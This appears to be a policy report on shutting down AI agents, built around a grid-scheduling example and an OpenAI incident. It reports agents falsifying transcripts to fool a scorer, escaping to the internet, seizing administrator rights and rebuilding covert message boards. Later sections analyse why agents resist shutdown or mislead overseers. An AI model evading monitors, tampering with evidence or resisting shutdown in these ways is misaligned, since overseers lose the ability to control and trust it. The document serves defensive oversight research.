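OpenAI has since set a time limit for checking alerts. In its report of 26 August, the company says it monitors models' reasoning and actions and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

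OpenAI appears to have described this check to Congress in a reply dated 31 August 2026, although several accounts give the date as 2 September. The Next Web (2026), which also describes the 30-minute limit, reports that a letter about OpenAI's automated shutdown work went to Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui on 2 September. But Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI on that date to answer the 31 August reply, which he called insufficient. Goryachev attributes the 30-minute limit to OpenAI's reply, but OpenAI had already published it in the August report.

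The limit puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, staff could let the test run once they had an explanation. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, but the alert was real. OpenAI's own estimate, made in hindsight, is that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

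The thirty minutes covers only checking the alarm. If a notification also takes its full half-hour, an hour can pass before anyone starts the pause, and the pause itself takes time. OpenAI's manual stop in September took about two and a half hours, five times the limit.

A single limit also can't suit every kind of harm. When the alarm has a one-in-ten chance of being real and a pause costs $50,000, waiting half an hour is worthwhile only if a real fault does less than $900,000 of harm an hour. If agents may be breaking into another company's systems, the harm could easily be greater, and OpenAI should count all of it in h even though most of it would fall on others.

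### Evidence that the agent can alter

A check within the time limit is useful only if the agent hasn't altered the evidence. In the July tests, agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and tried to hide from it how they had obtained their answers. They found a way to make the transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

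OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use, and that it found little evidence of agents trying to deceive human reviewers. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, a falsified transcript would mislead an investigator who relied on it, even though the agents meant to fool only the scorer.

Monitoring equipment is vulnerable too. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to stop the tool from detecting activity. But once an agent holds such credentials, staff should test the monitor before relying on a lack of alerts, for example by triggering a harmless event and checking that an alert arrives.

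For each piece of evidence, the grid company should ask who could have changed it. The agents calculate the expected load on each line themselves, so the company can't use that figure to clear them. A meter that reports directly to the control room is better evidence, and so is the trading platform's record of offers received. The agents could still corrupt the comparison if both meters send their readings through a computer that the agents can change.

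A cryptographic digest can reveal later changes to a log. Each new entry includes a digest of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the match with the next. An agent that controls the whole log could recalculate all the digests, so the company should send the latest digest to an outside firm every few minutes. This helps detect changes to entries already written, but it doesn't stop an agent from recording something false.

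### Danger that builds up in small steps

Even an accurate log may contain no single entry that justifies a stop. On 12 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run left a note in the software store asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents began exchanging notes the next day. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed the messages and some of the forbidden access. A month later, agents had administrator rights. Yet in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how significant the messages were.

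A monitor that checks each action separately can miss this kind of drift. Suppose the grid alarm sounds only when a schedule adds more than 10 MW to a line. If the agents add 2 MW every five minutes to a line carrying 400 MW, the line reaches its 500 MW limit after fifty schedules without triggering that alarm.

A cumulative alarm catches the drift earlier. It keeps a running total that starts at zero and can't fall below it. For each schedule, it adds the increase in load and subtracts an allowance for normal variation, say 1 MW. The alarm sounds when the total passes 10 MW. If the load rises by 2 MW per schedule, the total grows by 1 MW each time and passes 10 MW on the eleventh schedule, when the line carries 422 MW. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms.

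Agents that added only 0.9 MW each time would stay within the allowance but still reach the limit in a little over nine hours, so the company also needs to compare the current load with the last plan that a person approved. The same comparison works for permissions, open accounts and contacts with other agents, where small exceptions may have added up to far more than anyone agreed to.

When drift is harder to measure, staff can decide beforehand which combinations of events require a pause. OpenAI is developing triggers that include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. Such triggers work only if someone collects the reports in one place. If one team sees the messages and another sees the internet access, each may think it has too little reason to act.

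### Confirming that everything has stopped

Before ordering a stop, officials should know how they will verify that it worked, as Feldgoise and colleagues advise. A blank control-room screen shows only that one connection has closed, and the agents may still have jobs, copies and credentials elsewhere. The grid company could ask for the following evidence.

| What may remain | Evidence that it is inactive | What can mislead the checker |
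|---|---|---|
| Programs and sub-agents | The cloud company finds none running under any of the grid company's accounts | The agents' own register may omit some |
| Copies of the model | The developer finds every stored version and blocks anyone from loading it | An idle copy produces no traffic |
| Scheduled jobs | Engineers find no jobs left in any timer or queue | A weekly job can look inactive for six days |
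| Credentials | Each service refuses a test login, and engineers have replaced the keys that issue new ones | An agent may be able to create a fresh credential |
| Instructions already sent | Every power station reports an empty queue | The gateway's record may not match the station's |

OpenAI's clean-up shows why the search has to be thorough. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six running workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 areas of the software store that agents were using for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the model family had stopped. But on 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another saved version of the model, which a search for busy models could easily have missed because it received little traffic.

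Cancelling a credential isn't enough if the agent can make another. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to give themselves administrator access again. Deleting their account would have achieved little, because they could have created another account while the old signing key still worked. The person confirming a stop therefore has to replace the signing key as well as test the old logins.

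Silence is also weak evidence that a system has stopped. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and doesn't know why, so the drop in activity doesn't show that anyone had stopped them. If a leftover program is still running and contacts the outside world at random, once a day on average, the chance that it stays silent for T days is e^(−T), which is 96% after an hour, 37% after one day and 5% after three. A program that waits for a fixed date can stay silent much longer, so engineers still have to search the queues and storage.

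Some consequences continue after every agent has stopped. Casar's letter lists questions that OpenAI had left unanswered, including what happened to the credentials and data that the models took. Other people can use a stolen password after the agent is gone, so its owner must cancel it. The grid company should therefore ask each outside service whether the company's agents are still connected and what they downloaded or changed.

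### What evidence should allow a restart

OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows how an incomplete repair can look successful. The company had rebuilt the software store, removed the shared credential from new research work and blocked the route to administrator rights that it knew about. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), it believed it had fixed the problem. Agents then rebuilt their message board using a different mechanism.

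Cutting the link between the systems, as Gruetzemacher suggests for accidental incidents, wasn't enough in July. The agents still had tasks they couldn't complete honestly, so they found another way to communicate. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Before a restart, reviewers should therefore examine what led the agents to look for a way around the controls, as well as which gap they used.

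The reviewers also need enough tests. OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store on 6 July, then a successful attempt about 35 hours later. Three failures are weak evidence that a route is blocked. If each attempt independently had a 63% chance of success, three in a row would still fail 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Even 300 repetitions of one method reveal little about whether an agent could succeed with another, so testers should also look for new routes.

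After the attack, OpenAI began deciding case by case which models and tests could resume, restricting their network access and requiring monitoring and review. It didn't automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber tests. Companies have little legal guidance for setting such conditions. Perez found binding requirements about stopping in only seven of the forty instruments he surveyed, and no complete rule for when a system may resume.

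The grid company could require a written explanation of the fault, a list of earlier warnings that staff missed, and proof that the monitor now catches a replay of the incident. People who didn't build the repair should try to defeat it. The agents could then return in stages, as Anthropic's two withdrawn models did. The last stage of that return was Fable 5's worldwide release on 1 July 2026. For the first day, the grid company's agents would only propose schedules, while human schedulers kept control of the power stations. The agents could then run five stations, and later all thirty.

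The agents propose a schedule every five minutes, which gives 288 on the first day. If none is faulty, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of schedules are faulty under similar conditions. That doesn't rule out a fault that appears once a year, so engineers should also test the agents with the bad reading that caused the overload and with readings from the coldest evenings on record.

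## Decide what happens when nobody answers

Under every rule so far, the grid agents keep running unless someone orders a stop, even if the messaging service fails or the keyholders are asleep. The company could reverse this default with an expiring authorisation, a permission to run that lapses and stops the agents unless someone renews it. This would remove one cause of blocked shutdown, but a lost message or a forgotten renewal could then cause a wrongful stop.

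### Dead man's switches and fail-safe design

A dead man's switch acts when the person in charge stops responding. On many trains the driver holds down a pedal, and the brakes come on if he collapses and releases it. A forum post, *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, suggests a version for AI in which a mechanical timer cuts the power to a cluster of chips unless a person resets it. The timer works even if nobody has noticed a threat. But it only detects whether it has been reset, not whether a person decided to reset it. The weight of an unconscious driver's leg can hold a pedal down, and a script can renew a permission that a person was supposed to review.

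Fail-safe design applies the same idea to equipment, which goes to its safe state when it loses power or a signal. In a lift, springs press the brake closed and an electromagnet holds it open, so a power cut stops the lift. The air brakes at Lac-Mégantic did the opposite and released the train when they lost their air supply.

Stopping can be dangerous. A hospital ventilator that switched off whenever it lost its network connection could kill the patient, so it should keep its last setting and sound an alarm. On the grid, if the agents' permission expires when no human schedulers are available, the agents could be limited to small changes to the last plan a person approved.

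OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts combines the two defaults. Its models keep running without anyone having to renew permission, but an unresolved alert should lead to a pause. This avoids accidental stops when there are no alerts. The rule gives no protection if the monitor misses the danger or nobody is there to carry out the pause.

### A chip that needs permission to run

The case for expiry is strongest when the operator may lose contact with the equipment. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes it for AI chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. With expiry, such a chip stops because it receives no renewal.

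The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, and its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a nonce, here a random number of 128 bits. The chip sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
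3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuit, and checks that the licence matches the nonce.
5. If the licence passes, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work until it receives another licence.

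The allowance therefore measures computation, not time, so a chip running at half speed takes twice as long to use it up. Because the allowance resets to zero when a chip powers on, a data centre recovering from a blackout would need new licences before its chips could do any work.

Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), describes a simpler version that uses security hardware already on the chip. Each licence specifies a chip, a number of clock cycles and an ID number, which must be higher than any the chip has used before. The chip can store several licences to avoid interruptions, but this delays a shutdown. A chip with ten daily licences stored could run for ten days after the authoriser refused to issue more.

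A chip can slow down at expiry instead of halting completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for either, and the research organisation RAND has described a scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object to full shutdown because it also stops harmless work on the same chip. In their simulations of an NVIDIA A100, restricting one part of the memory system to an eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80%. Slowing a model gives people more time to respond, but the model can still overload a line with a single instruction.

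### Attacks, and how far the design has come

Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips. An attack by a government would be harder to resist. The table lists the main attacks he considers.

| Attack | Proposed defence |
|---|---|
| Use an old licence again | A new nonce for every licence |
| Run software only through unguarded parts of the chip | Check the layout so that blocks guard every route |
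| Disturb the licence check with a laser or a voltage change | Many separate blocks, which make the check at random times |
| Edit the circuits with an ion beam | Circuits too small for most such tools, with thousands of edits needed per chip |
| Plant a hidden flaw during manufacture | Take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips |
| Steal the authoriser's key | A quorum to use the key, and different keys for different batches of chips |
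| Destroy every copy of the key | Encrypted backups in several places |
| Cut the network | Licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup |

An attacker would have to defeat most of a chip's blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas finding one weakness is usually enough. 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a large AI chip. This redundancy doesn't protect the authoriser, though. A thief with the signing key could unlock every chip that accepts it, and someone who destroyed all copies of the key would permanently disable those chips.

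The design has not been built. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the feature. Barnett and colleagues gave hardware mechanisms a similarly low rating in 2025.

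A related device is slightly further developed. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, built a kill switch into the circuit designs of two graphics processors and confirmed that it accepted genuine signals and rejected replayed ones. The switch takes up less than a millionth of the chip's area. However, it turns the chip off only when it receives a signal, so it would not stop a chip shielded from signals.

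### How the default reverses the quorum

The grid company can use expiry without special chips by making its gateway refuse the agents' instructions once their permission lapses. It still has to decide how many keyholders must sign each renewal. If k of n must sign, the agents stop when n − k + 1 refuse, because too few are left to renew the permission. It therefore takes k people to keep the agents running, whereas under an ordinary stop rule it takes k people to stop them.

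The last column below applies the earlier quorum formula, assuming that each keyholder independently signs in time with probability 0.9 when nothing is wrong.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the agents | People who can keep them running | Chance that a renewal lapses by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
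| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% |

With daily renewal, a 4-of-5 rule would stop the agents by accident about every twelve days, a 3-of-5 rule about three times a year, and a 2-of-5 rule about once every six years. But under a 2-of-5 rule, any two keyholders could keep the agents running even if the other three wanted to stop them.

If everyone always answered, renewal by 4 of 5 would give the same result as a stop order by 2 of 5, since in both cases two people can stop the agents and four can prevent it. But if a keyholder is asleep and doesn't answer, their silence counts towards stopping the agents under the renewal rule and towards keeping them running under the stop-order rule.

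### How long permission should last

Suppose each permission lasts T hours and each renewal fails by accident with probability q. A year has 8,760 hours, so the expected number of accidental stops is

$$\frac{8760\,q}{T}$$

If keyholders decide to withhold the next renewal just after granting one, the agents can keep running for up to T hours, the time between renewals. If each renewal has a probability q = 0.0001 of failing by accident, hourly renewal causes about 0.88 accidental stops a year and lets the agents run for at most one hour after the decision. Daily renewal causes about 0.04 accidental stops a year and lets them run for up to 24 hours.

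The better choice depends on what each outcome costs. Let F be the cost of an accidental stop, h the harm per hour of running on, and r the number of times a year that a stop order fails and only expiry ends the danger. If the danger begins at a random moment, the agents run on for T/2 hours on average, and the yearly cost is

$$\frac{8760\,q}{T}\,F + r\,h\,\frac{T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 8760\,q\,F}{r\,h}}$$

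Suppose an accidental lapse in permission causes a pause that costs $50,000, a real fault does $10 million of harm an hour, and a needed stop order fails once in a hundred years. The best permission length is about 56 minutes. If each lapse instead causes a full shutdown that costs $2 million, the best length rises to nearly six hours.

Allowing one missed renewal greatly reduces accidental stops. With hourly renewal, the agents would stop only after two misses in a row, which has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.0001. That gives about 0.00009 accidental stops a year, or one in 11,000 years, but the agents can keep running for up to two hours without a renewal. Making each permission last two hours has the same two-hour limit but gives 0.44 accidental stops a year. The company could also make a signed refusal take effect at once, so that the agents get the extra hour only when no answer arrives.

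### When renewals fail together

The estimate of one accidental stop every 11,000 years is unrealistic because it assumes that missed renewals are independent, when renewals that depend on the same server fail together. Suppose the server breaks down once a year for three hours. Every hourly renewal in that period fails, so the agents stop even if the company allows one miss. Accidental stops then happen about once a year, more than 10,000 times the calculated rate.

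A permission has to last longer than the outages it is meant to cover. If the company renewed a 24-hour permission every hour, at least 23 hours would remain when an outage began, so a three-hour outage wouldn't interrupt the agents. But the agents could again keep running for up to a day after renewals stopped. A second renewal server, with its own power and network connection, would let the company keep the permission short.

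A storm that brings down power lines may also cut the link to the server, so the agents' permission would lapse just when scheduling is hardest. An attacker could cause the same lapse deliberately by blocking the renewals, without forging a stop order.

Even a one-hour permission lasts too long for the overloaded line, which passes its limit in twenty minutes. The keyholders therefore still need to be able to order a stop, with expiry as the backup if they can't.

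Expiry also has to cover work that the agents have already handed over. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a limit on how long each agent may run. This shuts down sub-agents that have lost the agent in charge of them, but it doesn't cancel a message that another service has already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026) demonstrated the problem in a small set of software tests in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. An action scheduled earlier still went through in two runs where they only cancelled the task, and in one where they only withdrew the authority behind it. It failed when they also blocked it at the service that would carry it out. On the grid, expiry should therefore clear the instructions waiting at the power stations, as an ordered stop does.

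### *Killswitch*: missed check-ins as votes to stop

*Killswitch* (2023), a story on the forum LessWrong that its author places somewhere between fiction and a design document, combines both defaults. A group of vetted people, known only by pseudonyms, watches over each AI project. Any one of them can halt it with a "live vote". The public then learns which group halted the project, but the member stays anonymous and so is protected from retaliation. Members must also check in every fifteen minutes for a project of normal risk and every five minutes for the riskiest. Each missed check-in adds a "dead vote", and most projects halt after three or five of these.

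The story gives no probabilities, but made-up numbers can illustrate how sensitive such a rule is. Suppose a group has 16 members, each member independently misses 1% of check-ins, and the project halts if three members miss the same check-in.

| Members | Time between check-ins | Misses that halt the project | Average time between accidental stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 minutes | 3 | 20 days |
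| 16 | 5 minutes | 3 | 7 days |
| 32 | 15 minutes | 3 | 2.6 days |
| 16 | 15 minutes | 5 | About 70 years |

As on the grid, the 70-year figure would not hold if a single outage affected several members at once. The story gives the example of an internet blackout that cuts off three members for six minutes and ends the project.

Frequent stops are tolerable in the story because AI projects last only days and normally end in a halt. But halting a project there includes burning the machines, which would make no sense for a grid scheduler that someone wants to restart in an hour. The voting rule is more useful than the method of stopping. It gives a deliberate decision more weight than a missed message, so one person can stop the system at once but a single lost connection can't. The grid company could let any keyholder pause the agents immediately, and also pause them if three keyholders miss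 the same check-in.

### Who controls the renewals

Whoever controls renewals can, by doing nothing, stop every system that needs them. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues see this as an advantage because it would let governments or an international body halt AI development after the chips had been sold. An authority could also misuse this power. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) points out that under one such proposal, from the Center for a New American Security, data centres that refused to report how they used their chips could lose the use of them.

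Ansari expects many countries to refuse chips that a foreign authority could disable. Sharing control among several governments would reduce that risk, but he rates shared control over AI training as "speculative". It has no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen when one signatory doesn't respond.

The programmer Vitalik Buterin has proposed a version for large-scale AI hardware, described in Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button to cut AI*. To keep running, each machine would need up to three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them non-military. The same signatures would work on every device, so the signatories could not single out one country's chips. But if all three signatures were compulsory, a dispute or breakdown at one body could stop the hardware everywhere.

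Chip makers also object to the security risk. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares built-in switches to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip that outsiders could exploit. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling unrestricted chips, but the stolen-key attack in Petrie's own analysis supports its point. The grid company avoids much of this risk by keeping renewals on its own gateway, where a mistake affects only its own agents.

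### When renewal becomes routine

Hourly renewal requires a keyholder to make 8,760 decisions a year. If the agents go seriously wrong about once a year, a keyholder who approves every request without looking will almost always be right. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that large volumes of agent activity tire overseers and lead them to trust automated systems too readily. A tired keyholder may eventually write a script to sign the renewals, and the agents would then keep running even if the keyholder were incapacitated.

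Automating the frequent renewals openly would be better. A separate computer in the control room could renew the permission every hour if the line meters match the agents' figures and the gateway's log shows no refused instructions. A person would sign once per shift, after reviewing the agents' recent decisions. The agents must have no access to that computer, because they could use it to renew their own permission without anyone's approval.

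### Chips already in use

Petrie's blocks have to be built into a chip when it is made, so they can't be added to existing chips. He cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips in use doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the blocks, older chips would provide half of the total after ten months and an eighth after thirty. But the older chips would still work, so a model that can run on them today could still run on them then.

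New chips may not get the feature either. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make companies verify where advanced chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly rules out requiring a kill switch.

Governments have to rely on knowing where older chips are, because someone has to find a chip that has no off-switch of its own before they can disconnect it. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments identify existing stockpiles, act against smuggling and limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Staff at those data centres can disconnect the chips by hand.

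## Reduce the AI system's own resistance to being stopped

Data-centre staff disconnect a chip only when told to, and an AI agent may be able to influence whether anyone gives that instruction. An AI system shows shutdown resistance when it avoids, delays or prevents a shutdown. Outside controls limit what resistance can achieve, but developers can also try to build systems that have less reason to resist.

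### Why almost any goal is a reason to avoid shutdown

An agent can have a reason to resist being stopped even if it places no value on running for its own sake, because it can't pursue its goal while stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the grid company trains its agents to save as much money as possible, and they save $1,000 an hour. By that measure, a ten-hour stop costs $10,000, so anything that cuts the chance of such a stop from 30% to 10% is worth $2,000.

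An agent may find it easier to influence the decision to use the switch than to interfere with the switch itself. The grid's gateway ignores any attempt by the agents to change its settings, but the keyholders who decide whether to use it rely on evidence and advice. An agent could slightly understate the forecast load on the line, or send the shift supervisor a reassuring explanation of an odd reading. It could also make its schedules so intricate that human schedulers would struggle to take over, which would make a stop more expensive. A developer who tested only whether the agents obey a stop order would miss these behaviours.

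Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set a broader standard. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without interfering. They list four requirements for a corrigible system:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
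- It preserves their ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

A grid agent that obeyed every stop order but kept quiet about a broken link to the gateway would fail the third requirement. If its sub-agents ignored stop orders, it would fail the fourth.

Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that never has a reason to deceive its programmers than penalise deception during training. They argue that a penalised agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. For example, a grid agent penalised for false statements might choose a true but misleading chart.

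### Why indifference to the button is hard to obtain

Soares and colleagues study a smaller version of the problem, in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The researchers want a goal that makes the agent shut down if the programmers press the button and do its normal work if they don't, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it creates must also obey the button.

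One approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 30% chance that someone presses the button. The agent can mislead the programmers, which reduces the chance to 5%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either action reduces the value of its work by 1 if nobody presses the button.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Mislead them | Alarm them |
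|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.2 | **8.75** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.05 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 11.8 | 9.35 | **15.3** |

With a reward of 4, the agent does best by misleading the programmers (0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 4 = 8.75). With a reward of 16, it does best by alarming them, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. It does best by leaving them alone only in the middle row, where shutdown is worth as much as continuing. This balance is called utility indifference.

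The balance is easily lost. If the agent finds a better way to work, worth 15 instead of 10, a fixed reward of 10 is too low, and the agent again expects more from misleading the programmers (13.8) than from not misleading them (13.5). The reward therefore has to change with the agent's expectations.

An agent that is indifferent to being shut down also has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. Repairing a broken cable takes effort and earns no reward, and if the button's software slows the agent down a little, deleting it is a small improvement. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore adds a separate condition that the system should want to preserve the button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, also consider sub-agents, and separate an agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and all its sub-agents have actually shut down. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew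 of no solution that met all their conditions.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study when a robot gains from having an off switch. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 − 4), and the robot switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Waiting is better because the human knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot in this game never loses by deferring to a human who always decides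 correctly, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

If the human errs with probability e, she sometimes vetoes a good action or allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e$$

Deferring to the human is worth more than 2 only while her error rate, e, is below 0.4. If she errs half the time, deferring is worth 1, and a robot acting purely in her interests would bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

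With the same payoffs, the robot does better by deferring only if the overseer makes mistakes less often than the robot expects to, so the limit on the overseer's error rate is lower when the robot is more confident in its own judgement.

| Chance the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect overseer | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
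| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

An approval procedure that is reliable enough for an error-prone agent may therefore be too unreliable for a more accurate one, or for one that merely overestimates its accuracy.

Vetoing good schedules reduces an agent's incentive to defer more than letting bad ones through. Suppose two keyholders must approve each unusual schedule, and each approves a good one in time with probability 0.9. Good schedules then go ahead only 81% of the time. For an agent that is 95% sure its schedule is good, deferring is worth at most 7.7, compared with 9 for acting at once. If schedules instead go ahead unless a keyholder objects, and the keyholders miss a third of the bad ones but never block a good one, deferring is worth 9.3.

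An expiring authorisation that often lapses by accident creates the same problem as the two-keyholder rule. The company may still want the agent to stop when nobody renews the authorisation, because a bad schedule could cause a blackout, but it can't then expect the agent to defer out of self-restraint. It has to enforce the rule at the gateway and reduce the number of accidental refusals.

### What the robot has to be uncertain about

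Making the robot less certain strengthens its reason to defer but makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so a grid agent with thousands of possible schedules would lose more than a robot with two actions. But when the human can make mistakes, the robot needs some uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with none would disable the switch.

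Training can also make people look less reliable to an AI system than they are. Developers commonly ask raters to choose the better of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, 2025) point out that a rater who can't compare the answers still has to pick one, and may pick differently next time. A system that learns from these choices may treat a careful person as error-prone and so have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and his colleagues recommend letting raters say that two answers are incomparable.

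The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being switched off by people who didn't want to be drugged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had another, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and decide for itself.

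### Interruptions during training

Operators also stop agents that are still learning, and these agents can learn to avoid whoever stops them. Suppose the day shift pauses an AI scheduler in training whenever it loads a line close to its limit, but the night shift doesn't. Risky schedules then save less money during the day, so the scheduler may learn to use them at night.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) addresses an AI system's resistance to being stopped. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise it, the paper treats an interruption as something that forces the agent to behave differently for a while. It shows that, with some limits on how often interruptions happen, certain learning methods still arrive at the behaviour they would have reached without any. These methods, called off-policy, estimate how well the agent could do with its best actions,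 even if it did something else during training, so a forced pause doesn't count against the behaviour that came before it.

However, the agent doesn't learn why the operators intervened. If the company rewards savings and forgets to penalise overloads, the trainee will learn to overload lines as if nobody had ever stopped it. The result also covers only how an agent learns, so it doesn't rule out a trained agent planning ahead to avoid a stop.

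### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 which agents would leave a shutdown button alone. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. He proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent will try to cause or prevent the press, depending on which outcome it prefers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out these assumptions, which include that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

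In his second theorem, Thornley argues that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. His third theorem concerns how patience makes an agent more willing to tamper with the shutdown button. Suppose tampering loses an agent 1 unit of value now and gains it 1.2 units at the next step. An agent that values the next step at 90% of the present counts the gain as 1.08, so it tampers. An agent that values the next step at 80% counts the gain as 0.96, so it doesn't. A grid scheduler has to be patient, because power stations that take hours to start must begin warming up long before the evening peak.

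Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog that would like to eat something it found in the street may still drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and the agent may care about respecting the request. This is a good reply for an agent that already gives enough weight to people's wishes, but developers would have to establish that it does. The reply is less helpful if the agent manipulates the keyholders earlier so that they never make the request.

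### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. The agent would prefer one outcome to another only if it ran for the same length of time in both. It would prefer saving $2,000 in an hour to saving $1,000 in an hour, but have no preference between a one-hour run and a five-hour run.

Incomplete preferences differ from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer one of them once a dollar is added to it. An agent with incomplete preferences still has no preference after the dollar is added, just as someone who can't choose between two careers may remain undecided after one employer offers an extra dollar. Small changes in what the agent could gain by running longer therefore don't give it a reason to tamper with the shutdown button.

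Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents this way in 2026. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to make the game last longer. The researchers scored each agent's neutrality by how evenly it chose among the possible lengths:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

When a game has two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, while one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47. A separate usefulness score compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

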